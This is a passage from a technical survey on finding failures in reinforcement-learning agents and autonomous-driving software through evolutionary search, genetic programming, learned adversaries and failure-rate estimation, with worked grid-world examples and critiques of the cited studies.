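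A join makes sense only if the agent could plausibly pass from the first recording to the second. The tested agents compute a Q-value for each action, which is the return they expect after taking it. STARLA treats two states s₁ and s₂ as equivalent if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the comparison is. Suppose the Q-values for "left" and "right" are 4.31 and 4.87 in one state and 4.45 and 4.92 in another. With d at 0.5, both states give 9 and 10, so STARLA can cut the two recordings there and swap their endings. With d at 0.1, they give 44 and 49 in one case and 45 and 50 in the other, so it cannot.

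Mutation slightly alters one state in a recording, for example the position of the cart in Cart Pole. STARLA then runs the simulator, because the change can affect everything that follows. Crossover happens 75% of the time, while mutation is infrequent enough to keep the amount of simulation low.

Three scores guide the search, and STARLA tries to minimise each of them:

- **Reward.** The total reward of the episode.
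- **Predicted safety.** One minus the probability of failure that a separately trained classifier predicts for the episode.
- **Certainty.** The average gap between the probability of the action the agent chose and that of its second choice. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the gap is only 0.04, and a small disturbance may change the agent's mind.

On Cart Pole, reward alone does not reliably indicate failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the cart runs off the end of its track, but treat a falling pole as normal behaviour. The agent earns one point for each step until either happens, so the shortest episodes have the lowest rewards, and many of these may have ended because the pole fell. The classifier can distinguish these episodes from failures because it is trained on episodes with known outcomes.

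The classifier looks at which groups of equivalent states occur in an episode and ignores their order. For Cart Pole, it learned from 2,111 episodes, including 733 failures. With d at 0.005, there were 195,073 groups of states and the classifier's accuracy was 63%, slightly lower than it would have been from always predicting "no failure". The high accuracy that Zolfagharian and colleagues report therefore depends on coarser groups, which also make crossover matches easier to find.

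When the search ends, STARLA replays the promising recordings in the simulator. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives it the recorded state as input instead of the current one, and discards the episode if the action still differs. The table compares the remaining failures with those from random testing, for equal numbers of executed episodes. Two rows include the 1,500 random episodes from which the search starts in the episode count, and the other two exclude them.

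| Task | Starting episodes | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| Cart Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

These are averages over 20 runs of the search, and the differences are statistically significant. But the agents were weak. The Cart Pole agent failed in a third of its episodes under random testing. Random testing sometimes beat guided search on the far more reliable agents that Lin and colleagues tested. STARLA also needs failures to train its classifier, and 1,500 random episodes of a well-trained policy may contain none. Zolfagharian and colleagues partly solve this by adding episodes from the agent's training, when it made more mistakes.

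The replay rule is another weak point. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify swapping the agent's observation on the grounds that the two states are similar. Where the agent deviated on Cart Pole, 94% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the direction of two vectors, not their magnitude. If the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed all double, the distance is zero, although the pole is much closer to falling. Some of the failures may therefore depend on a false observation. The researchers argue that real sensors are noisy too, but then they are partly testing robustness to sensor errors, which they set out to avoid.

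### Other road users as the adversary

Driving scenarios usually include other road users, and the search evolves their behaviour. *AV-Fuzzer* (2020) uses a genetic algorithm to change the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles so that the tested car has as little room as possible to avoid a collision. It found more safety violations in Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system, than existing test methods did, and found them more efficiently. The researchers sorted the violations into five types.

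A driving simulation takes much longer than a run in the grid world, so testers try to predict which children are worth running. One way is to fit a decision tree to the results so far. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the pedestrian start less than 20 metres away?" and then "Is the car going faster than 40 km/h?". The answers divide the scenarios into regions, some of which contain mostly failures. The search breeds its next scenarios in those regions and uses the results to improve the tree. On an industrial automotive system, combining evolutionary search with decision trees in this way did better than a baseline evolutionary search. The questions also give engineers a rough description of when the system fails. But each question tests only one quantity, so a tree needs many questions to describe a danger that depends on a combination, such as speed relative to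 distance.

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a tool that uses a neural network to filter candidate scenarios. In each generation, AutoFuzz trains the network on all earlier results to predict whether a new scenario will cause a violation unlike those already found. It ranks the candidates by this prediction and keeps the most promising. Among these, it adjusts those with less confident predictions, using the network's gradient to find small changes that raise the predicted chance of a violation. AutoFuzz needs no gradient from the driving software, so it can test software whose inner workings the testers cannot see.

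These changes can produce invalid scenarios. If the car in front must start at least ten metres ahead and the gradient moves it to eight, AutoFuzz moves it to ten, the nearest permitted value. AutoFuzz takes the basic rules for a valid scenario from the simulator's programming interface, which specifies the available maps, vehicles, pedestrians, weather and road conditions. Without such rules, the search would waste many of its attempts on scenarios that the simulator rejects.

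Zhong and colleagues tested AutoFuzz on four driving systems, one of them learning-based, in five kinds of traffic situation. AutoFuzz found on average 10–39% more unique violations per situation than the best competing method. The competing methods included adapted versions of earlier evolutionary searches, including one that used a decision tree and one that used a neural network. Fine-tuning the learning-based system on the scenarios that had caused violations reduced its violations by 75–100%.

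In all these tests, a person chose the type of situation. Zhong and colleagues started from common causes of crashes in US statistics, such as a leading vehicle that has stopped, and used the search to set the positions, speeds and weather. In one resulting crash, the leading car brakes for a pedestrian just as the tested car is about to turn right, and the tested car runs into it. AutoFuzz can vary the timing of such an event, but it would not add a second pedestrian who distracts the first unless the tester had provided for one. Adding one without that provision requires scenarios whose structure can change, as in genetic programming.

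### One failure, a thousand copies

A genetic algorithm that has found one failure tends to keep finding it. Suppose a layout with the fatal dead end has the highest score, and that it and each of its descendants leave two copies in the next generation. Its descendants fill a population of 100 within seven generations. After that, crossover mostly combines layouts that have the same dead end.

Driving tests have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that placing an object in the car's path easily causes a crash, and changing the object's colour then produces what looks like another. They therefore count a violation as unique only if its starting configuration differs from the others by at least a user-set threshold. *scenoRITA*, another evolutionary test generator for self-driving software, also removes duplicate tests. It lets every property of an obstacle mutate, which produces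 more varied scenarios, and checks each run for five kinds of problem, including driving that could make passengers motion-sick.

Even with a threshold on configurations, irrelevant differences can count as variety. Two layouts with ten obstacles each may share the five that form the dead end and differ in the other five. They reveal the same flaw, but a simple count treats them as half different. A diversity archive can instead sort failures by what happened in the run. In the grid world, it could have one slot for each square on which the agent fails, and keep only the highest-scoring layout in each slot. A thousand versions of the dead end would then occupy a single slot, and the algorithm could choose parents equally from all the occupied slots. The choice of slots still matters, because two different flaws can lead the agent into the same pit, and the archive would then keep a layout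 for only one of them.

Using several scores can also keep a population varied, as with parents A and B, but the search then needs a way to rank scenarios that do well on different scores. The usual rule is that one scenario beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This rule ranks fewer pairs of scenarios as the number of scores grows. If the scores are unrelated, the chance that one of two random scenarios beats the other is 1/2 with two scores, 1/4 with three, and only 1/512 with ten. With many scores, most scenarios therefore tie, and selection has little basis for choosing between them.

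Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore use MOSA, a selection method for many objectives that first keeps the best episode on each score. In the grid world, it would keep parent A for its closeness to the pit and parent B for its detour. An episode that is extreme on one score is more useful to a tester than one that is mediocre on all three, so MOSA does not look for good compromises between scores. Its archive stores every episode that passes the threshold on at least one score.

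Engineers still have to interpret the scenarios in an archive, even a varied one. In *AV-Fuzzer* (2020), the researchers analysed and classified the scenarios after the search. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), which does not use a genetic algorithm, goes further by describing a policy's weaknesses as properties that a program can measure in any scenario. It then generates new environments around the most important weakness.

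The policies in this case have to find an object in a house. For DD-PPO, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the top weakness is an object that is visible from only a small part of its room, which lowers the success rate by 28.5 points. For Uni-NaVid, a navigation model that also understands language, the top weakness is a route on which the object stays out of sight for most of the way, which lowers the success rate by 37.3 points. A tester can compute either property for thousands of new houses without running the agent, and can check whether an archive contains many different flaws or the same flaw many times. Both weaknesses involve objects that are hard to see, but they are not the same, so testers who rely on failures transferring between agents, as failures did in the mazes of Ruderman and colleagues, could miss the weakness that matters most for a particular policy.

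## Genetic programming: evolving scenarios as programs

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are small programs instead of lists of numbers. Each entry in a list has a fixed meaning, such as the speed of the leading car. When the candidate is a program that builds the world and controls the disturbances, mutation and crossover can change its structure as well as its numbers. They can add a pedestrian, repeat an obstacle or make a fault depend on a condition.

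The condition can depend on what the tested agent does. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives an example in Scenic, a language for writing driving scenarios. A loop checks the distance between a badly parked car and the tested car, and the parked car pulls out once that distance falls below a set value. A scenario encoded as a list of numbers could instead have the parked car pull out at a fixed time, say four seconds after the start, but a slower tested car would still be far away and in no danger. A repaired controller could then pass the test merely because it arrives later.

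A tester who suspects that cars pulling out are a problem can write this loop by hand and use an ordinary genetic algorithm to tune the trigger distance. Genetic programming is more useful when the tester does not know which condition matters.

### Trees and grammars

A computer can store such a program as a tree. Each branching point holds an operation, such as "repeat", and the branches below it hold the operation's inputs, down to single numbers. Subtree crossover picks one point in each of two parent trees and swaps everything below those points. Mutation picks a point and replaces everything below it with a new random subtree.

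Unrestricted swaps would produce nonsense, such as an instruction to repeat a wall "left" times. Programmers avoid this with a grammar, a set of rules that specify what each type of piece may contain. This one describes small scenario programs for the grid world:

```
Scenario  → Layout, Rule
Layout    → wall | pit | go to (Number, Number) | move Direction
            | Layout; Layout | repeat Number [Layout]
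Rule      → when Condition: Fault | Rule; Rule
Condition → step Number | agent moves Direction
Fault     → stall Number | hide pits Number
```

Crossover may only swap conditions with conditions and layouts with layouts. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) also restricts crossover to parts of the same type, but it evolves controllers instead of tests.

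Another encoding keeps the list of numbers and adds a grammar. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, evolve variable-length lists of integers, where each integer determines which grammar rule to apply next. Crossover can cut these lists anywhere and the result still follows the grammar, provided the list does not run out before the program is complete. The drawback is that changing an early integer can alter the meaning of all the later ones.

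### A worked example

The scenarios in this example are invented. They use the agent that walks along the bottom edge into dead ends, but there is no pit, so a dead end only delays the agent. The layout program moves a cursor around the grid and places walls. During a stall, the agent's commands have no effect.

```
Parent A
  layout: go to (5, 2); repeat 3 [wall; move right]; move down; wall
  rule:   when step 10: stall 5

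Parent B
  layout: go to (3, 8); wall
  rule:   when agent moves left: stall 1
```

Parent A builds the familiar dead end, with walls at (5, 2), (6, 2), (7, 2) and (8, 1). The agent walks in as far as (7, 1) and moves left three times to get out. The stall increases the number of steps it takes to reach the goal from 24 to 29. In parent B, the wall is not in the agent's way, so the agent never moves left and the stall never happens.

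Crossover swaps the two conditions, "step 10" and "agent moves left". Child 1 has the dead end and a five-step stall after every move to the left, so the agent needs 24 + 3 × 5 = 39 steps. Child 2 has the harmless wall and a one-step stall on step 10.

Mutation then changes "repeat 3" in child 1 to "repeat 5". The program now places five walls in a row, and the wall that closes the dead end moves to (10, 1). The agent has to move left five times and would need 28 + 5 × 5 = 53 steps, but it runs out of time after 50.

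| Scenario | Steps | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 29 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Parent B | 18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Child 1 | 39 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Child 2 | 19 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Child 1 after mutation | 50, out of time | −0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |

A policy that first goes up the left edge achieves the best possible return in every row. Regret is so low for parent A because its timed stall slows this policy too. The stall in child 1 affects only policies that turn back.

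The mutation changed one number. In a list of obstacles, the same change would mean adding two walls and moving a third, and a list with room for only five obstacles could not hold the six walls. The example also depended on some luck, because a search that ranked scenarios by regret could easily have discarded parent B. Its regret is zero, since its useful condition does nothing until it is combined with a layout that makes the agent turn back.

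A program can follow the grammar and still not be sensible. If the mutation had chosen 6 instead of 5, the cursor would have left the grid, so the simulator needs a rule for that case. The grammar also allows "when step 1: stall 50", which makes every policy run out of time, so the search needs a score such as regret to rule out such programs.

### Bloat

Suppose a later crossover adds "when step 60: stall 9" to the mutated child. Every run ends by step 50, so the new rule never takes effect and the score stays the same. But such useless code can help a program's descendants survive. If half of the points in a tree matter, a random change hits one of those points half the time, but only one time in ten once useless code has made the tree five times larger. Large trees therefore pass on their working parts undamaged more often, and programs tend to grow over the generations without scoring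 better, which researchers call bloat.

Bloated programs take longer to run, and an engineer has to find the few lines that cause the failure among many that do nothing. The simplest remedy is to limit program size. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) limits trees to ten levels. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2024) limits them to 300 nodes, a size its programs never reached in 40 generations. A tester can also subtract a small penalty from the score for each node, or use a mutation that replaces a piece of the program with a smaller part of that piece.

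Different programs can also build the same scenario. For example, "repeat 2 [wall; move right]" does the same as "wall; move right" written twice. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore identify duplicate tests by comparing the inputs that the programs generate rather than the programs themselves.

### Howard's proposed test harness

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes using genetic programming to find situations in which a robot dithers. His agent plans routes through a ten-by-ten grid with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path. It learns by adding costs to squares where it had bad experiences. If two routes cost almost the same and the agent replans at every step, a tiny change in the costs can make it turn left, then right, then left again.

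Howard describes 14 patterns of this kind and gives each a detector and an escape rule. For the agent that keeps changing direction, the detector counts how often the first step of its plan changes. The escape rule then commits the agent to one route for several steps, unless it meets a danger or a much better route. Howard argues that an agent with all these detectors and rules could still be late, slow to obey or wasteful over a whole journey. His test harness, software that would generate and run tests, is meant to find such cases.

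Each candidate scenario in the harness has three parts:

- **Map grammars** place corridors, the edges of the explored area, ruts that are slightly easier to enter than to leave, and "mirage bands" that look more valuable than they are.
- **Cost and risk layers** assign costs to squares, including bad memories planted in advance and penalties for uncertainty.
- **Perturbation scripts** create near-ties between plans, make the real cost of a route differ from the predicted cost, or cause the agent to switch policies.

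The fitness is the sum of many measures of bad behaviour. The first three in the table correspond to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Howard uses as shorthand for safety, obedience and efficiency. The others measure indecision.

| Measure | What the harness would count |
|---|---|
| Delay in giving aid | Time until the agent reaches someone who needs help |
| Delay after "proceed" | Time the agent waits although a safe move exists |
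| Wasted energy | Energy used per metre, compared with the plan |
| Flip rate | Reversals of direction in 20 steps |
| Plan edits | Changes to the beginning of the plan per episode |
| Mismatch | Steps, out of 50, on which plan and beliefs disagree by more than a set limit |
| Meandering | Turns per metre |
| Freezing | Steps, out of 20, on which the agent stands still although a safe move exists |
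| Detour | Path length compared with the lowest-risk plan |

The fitness also includes how long the agent's planning modules disagree and the agent's regret relative to an oracle with consistent beliefs. Without the regret term, the search could increase the delay in giving aid simply by placing the victim far away.

The harness would run each scenario on the unmodified controller with many random seeds and combine the results, but Howard does not specify how. An average would favour scenarios that cause moderate trouble in every run, while a maximum would favour those that cause a disaster in a single run.

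Howard's main claim is that evolution will find scenarios in which the agent stays just below every detector's threshold and still arrives very late. Suppose one detector triggers at five reversals of direction in 20 steps and another at five frozen steps in 20. In every 20 steps, the agent takes a single step back at two separate points and stands still for four steps. Each step back involves two reversals and wastes two steps, so the agent makes four reversals and wastes eight steps in total. A 60-step route then takes 100 steps without triggering either detector.

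This is likely if the controller includes the escape rules, because a scenario that triggers a detector also triggers the rule that ends the delay. Scenarios that stay below the threshold keep their delay and score higher. But Howard's fitness function also rewards reversals and freezing directly, which pushes the search towards the behaviour that the detectors catch. Which effect is stronger depends on the weights of the measures, which Howard does not give.

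He expects two other kinds of failure. In one, the agent's short-range and long-range planners disagree for so long that the agent repeatedly fails to act on "proceed". In the other, tiny changes in the scores make the agent switch policies repeatedly in a corridor and waste energy.

Howard writes that genetic programming "tends to evolve" such cases, but he reports no run of the harness. The only experiment in the paper simulates an agent that takes detours around squares where it had bad experiences. He also does not write out a grammar or give a population size for the harness. The harness is supposed to deliver failures with "minimal sufficient causes", but nothing in its fitness function keeps the scenarios small, so a tester would have to prune them afterwards. Howard also proposes a loop that would use genetic programming again to repair the controller with the failures found.

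### Experiments on cars, drones and engines

There is very little direct evidence that genetic programming finds failures in learned policies. The closest experiments tested hand-designed controllers. Related work uses genetic programming for other purposes, such as generating assumptions about a component's environment in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021).

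Corso and Kochenderfer come closest to what Howard proposes. They evolved descriptions, written in signal temporal logic, of disturbances that make a simulated car crash. A description might be "the oncoming car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds". For each description, the algorithm generates several matching sequences of disturbances and runs them in the simulator. A sequence's score is its probability of occurring if it causes a crash, and zero otherwise. A description's fitness is the average of these scores, so the best descriptions produce disturbances that are likely to occur and reliably cause crashes.

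The search evolved 1,000 descriptions over 30 generations. The tested car followed fixed rules for keeping its distance and crossing junctions. Corso and Kochenderfer compared the final descriptions with importance sampling that made large disturbances more common.

| Situation | Evolved description | Crash rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn 1 | The oncoming car accelerates hard at the start | 96.8% | 0.8% |
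| Left turn 2 | The oncoming car signals a turn but drives straight on | 99.4% | – |
| Left turn 3 | The oncoming car signals a turn or brakes hard at the start | 16.4% | 0.18% |
| Crosswalk 1 | The pedestrian keeps one exact acceleration | 100% | 13% |
| Crosswalk 2 | The same, with another acceleration and an error in the measured speed | 100% | 8% |

(For the missing baseline the paper prints 9.20, which cannot be a crash rate.)

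The description for the second left turn points directly to a flaw in the car, which trusts the other driver's turn signal. The crosswalk results are less informative than they look, because the description fixes the pedestrian's acceleration exactly. The pedestrian therefore walks the same way in every run, and the 100% is the rate for only that way of crossing.

The crash rates also don't account for the number of runs the search needs. Evolving 1,000 descriptions over 30 generations can require testing 30,000 descriptions, each in several runs. On the first left turn, the baseline needs only 125 runs on average to produce a crash. The search is therefore an inefficient way to find a first failure, but it gives engineers a short explanation of the failure and a way to produce more crashes of the same kind. The grammar covers only the disturbances and their timing, so it cannot express a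 rule such as "brake when the tested car begins to turn".

Mandrioli and colleagues tested the controllers of a small drone, a car engine and a light aircraft. Engineers design such controllers on the assumption that the machine behaves linearly. For a drone, this means that doubling a small movement should double the response, combining two movements should add their responses, and starting a movement later should only delay the response. The evolved programs scale, add and delay simple movements to build more complex ones. Applying the same operations to the recorded responses to the simple movements predicts how the drone should respond to the combination. A deviation reveals behaviour that the designers did not expect.

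Large, fast movements cause such deviations easily, but nobody expects a drone to follow them. The fitness therefore penalises tests in which the machine strays too far from the path it was told to follow:

fitness = D / b^(c(E − E₀))

Here D is the deviation from the predicted response, E is the average distance from the commanded path, and E₀ is the largest acceptable distance. For the drone, E₀ was 0.15 metres, b was about 2.72 and c was 6.66. An average distance of 0.3 metres therefore divides the score by 2.7, and 0.6 metres divides it by 20.

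The operations also keep the inputs within a permitted range, which the grammar alone would not do. When a program adds two movements, it halves the sum, and when it scales a movement, it multiplies it by a fraction of the largest factor allowed.

Mandrioli and colleagues compared each search, which took about 2,240 tests, with 3,200 random programs from the same grammar. Average fitness was higher for the evolved programs than for the random ones, at 0.09 against 0.01 for the drone, 19.77 against 1.84 for the engine and 0.71 against 0.17 for the aircraft. In one test, the drone lost height when it tilted to fly sideways, because less of its thrust pointed upwards. The researchers traced this to an unexpected interaction between the controllers for height and horizontal position. These results show that evolution improved on random programs, but the researchers did not evolve lists, so they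 don't show that programs were better than lists.

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used the grammar of a scenario language to generate tests for Baidu Apollo, although they called their method fuzzing, not genetic programming. They expressed 24 Chinese traffic laws in a formal language and searched for as many different ways of breaking them as possible. Apollo broke 14 of the laws, and 173 of the tests caused accidents. In one test, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but hesitated so long that it crossed on red.

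### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

The controllers tested in these experiments stay fixed during the search. O'Reilly and colleagues' RIVALS framework instead uses genetic programming to evolve both a population of attacks on computer networks and a population of defences. A simulator runs attacks against defences, and each program's fitness depends on how well it does against its opponents.

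Testing each of 100 attacks against each of 100 defences takes 10,000 simulations per generation. Pairing each program with a single opponent takes only 100, but a weak attack can then score well because it happened to be paired with a weak defence.

Evolving both sides also causes problems that a fixed opponent does not:

- One side may become so strong that the other can no longer improve.
- The populations may go in circles, with attack strategies returning once the defences against them have disappeared.
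- A program may specialise in beating a few opponents and neglect the rest.
- A population may lose the ability to beat an opponent that it used to beat.

Archives of earlier programs help with these problems. They also help with ranking, because scores from different generations are earned against different opponents and so are not comparable. RIVALS therefore collects attacks and defences from many runs, tests every attack against every defence, and ranks them on the results.

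O'Reilly and colleagues describe three applications. In the first, attackers try to overload a peer-to-peer network. A simple attack program chooses which servers to disable and for how long. A more complex one includes a condition that changes the attack while it is under way, based on feedback from the network. This is the only application in which the programs adapt during a contest. The second tests how well a network divided into zones contains malware, and the search found strong attacks that the researchers had not identified in advance. The third uses decoy machines to mislead intruders who are scanning a network, and the search found settings that made scans much easier to detect. O'Reilly and colleagues do not give failure rates for these results.

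They also compared ten security projects and found only two that combine genetic programming with two populations that evolve against each other, both part of RIVALS. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention more recent work in which attackers evolve against groups of agents whose policies are changing. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs also compete in robot security, but language models revise them between contests, without a population or selection.

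## Learned adversaries and estimates of how often a policy fails

Testers can use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second network that controls the disturbances and is rewarded when the tested policy does badly. A genetic algorithm usually fixes the disturbances before the run starts, but a trained adversary observes the run and chooses a new disturbance at every step. In the grid world, the adversary could learn to make the agent slip only beside a pit. Testers can also train a network to predict where the policy will fail, and use the predictions to estimate how often the policy fails.

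### Forces on a robot's body

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary alongside a policy to make the policy more robust. They started from the idea that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, there is extra drag on the robot's feet. An adversary that pushes on the robot can represent many differences between simulation and reality without the designers having to list them.

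At each step, the policy and the adversary both observe the state. The policy chooses motor commands and the adversary chooses forces. The policy receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. The objective is again minimax return, with forces in place of layouts. Solving the game exactly would take too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between training the policy with the adversary fixed and training the adversary with the policy fixed. If the adversary never changed, the policy could learn to withstand only that adversary's pushes.

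The designers decide where the adversary can push. It acts on the torso and both feet of a two-legged runner, on the foot of a hopping robot, and on the centre of a pole balanced on a cart. They also limit its strength, because the policy never succeeds against an adversary that is too strong, as Dennis and colleagues found with their one-legged robot.

When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to go even faster to keep the pole up, and may run off its track. A push in the opposite direction would do less harm, because the cart could respond by slowing down.

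Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and compared them with policies trained without it. In tests without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies received higher average rewards in all four of the harder tasks. The best adversarially trained policy outscored the best policy trained without the adversary only in running (5,444 against 5,093) and walking (5,854 against 5,418). It was slightly worse in swimming and hopping, where the benefit was fewer bad training runs. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

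The researchers also held the finished policies fixed and trained a new adversary against them. The policies trained with an adversary again earned more reward. These results are all rewards, so they do not show how often the robots fell.

### Opponents that never stand up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the adversary much less power. It controls another player in the same simulated world and can affect the tested policy only by moving its own body. The tested policies controlled humanoid robots in two-player games. They had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps.

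The tested policy stays fixed, so it acts as part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train the adversary. The adversary receives a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Training it does not require access to the tested policy's weights. It took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the tested policies, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

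In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time, while the adversary wins 86%. The adversary stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the adversary made the runner lose. They replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a constant typical value, so the runner could not see the blocker. The table shows how often the blocker won.

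| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blindfolded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but is almost unbeatable against the adversary. A blocker that lies limp or moves at random wins less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's falls. The adversary has found particular positions that make the runner's network produce bad actions.

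The attack is weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One tested policy fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its opponent (15 instead of 24), though a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

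Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. This adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. Testers can repeat this process to find a second weakness after engineers have fixed the first.

### The most likely failure

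In many systems, a sufficiently extreme disturbance always causes a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state of the simulation, the adversary has to

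maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the run ends in a failure

The probability of each disturbance comes from a model that experts can write or a program can learn from data. The adversary's reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end of the run, the adversary also receives a bonus if the policy failed, or a penalty equal to how far the run was from a failure.

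Suppose each of the agent's moves in the grid world slips one time in fifty, and two different 18-step runs end in a pit. One requires a single slip and the other requires three. Their log-probabilities are

ln 0.02 + 17 ln 0.98 = −4.26

3 ln 0.02 + 15 ln 0.98 = −12.04

The run with one slip is 2,401 times more likely. An adversary rewarded only for failure would earn the same reward for either run, although the one-slip run is much more useful to an engineer.

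Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They had only the compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their adversary chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. A seed always produces the same disturbance in the same state, so the adversary can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and runs more simulations from branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Engineers can also reproduce a failed run exactly by replaying its seeds.

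The adversary caused a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the aircraft had coordinated in pairs on which should climb and which should descend, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

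The likelihoods are only as accurate as the disturbance model. Some near-collisions required a pilot to climb or dive suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than the model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic warning that was not simulated.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. This excludes most failures that no system could avoid. Searches over 2,700 encounters found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, did. The comparison is imperfect because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two systems respond differently, so one aircraft may have had an easier flight.

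*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning in tests of self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur and needed less computation.

### Learning from weaker agents

All these adversaries learn from graded scores or from failures that happen reasonably often. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes of that policy would include about three falls, far too few to train a network on.

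This is why Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on data already collected from earlier versions of the agent. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed almost constantly, and kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the racing car. The predictor takes the starting state, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions, and outputs a probability of failure.

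The reasoning is clearest if the true probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

where g describes how dangerous the starting state x is and h describes how unreliable version θ of the agent is. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the final version, but this does not affect the search. If it predicts 4% and 2% for two poses when the true figures are 0.04% and 0.02%, it still ranks them correctly.

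Before each run, the tester draws a new batch of starting states and picks the one the predictor rates riskiest. This prevents the search from getting stuck on one state that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. The table shows the median number of episodes to a first failure for five agents per task. The standard batch was 1,000 starting states for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
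|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Predictor, a tenth of the standard batch | 23 | 173 |
| Predictor, standard batch | 5 | 33 |
| Predictor, ten times the standard batch | 3 | 11 |

Larger batches put more trust in the predictor, and on both tasks this trust paid off.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. In the grid world, early versions of the agent might fall into pits because they have not yet learned to avoid them, while the final version falls only because of its habit when leaving dead ends. A predictor trained on the early versions would choose layouts with many pits and could overlook dead ends.

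A trained policy may not fail in exactly the same situations as it did during training. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the exact starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of the old poses, although it still fell from others.

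*BlinkMimic* (2026), which describes a humanoid that copies recorded movements, gives a reason to doubt failure data from training. During training, the policy acts with added noise and in randomised conditions, so its failures differ from those of the finished policy. The developers therefore regularly run the deployment version under deployment conditions, and start 15% of new practice runs at or shortly before the points where it failed. This measures the policy that will be deployed, but works only if that policy still fails often enough for its failures to be counted. Uesato and colleagues partly address the noise problem by giving their predictor the amount of noise as an input.

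### Estimating the failure rate

Importance sampling turns the failures found in this way into an estimate of the failure rate by weighting them. If scenario x has probability P(x) in normal use and the tester chooses it with probability Q(x), the estimated failure rate after n runs is

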